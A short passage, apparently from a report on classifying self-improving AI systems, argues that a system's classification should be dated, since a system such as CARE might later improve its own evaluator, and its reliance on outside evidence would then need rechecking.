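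The profile also needs a date, because what a system improves can change over time. Chen, Wang and Qu note that one system may improve its answers first, then its evaluator and later its research methods, and that their classification records these as three separate cases. CARE could change in this way, since Jiang and colleagues suggest that its evaluator might one day improve alongside the model. CARE's entry for outside evidence would then need rechecking after every round.
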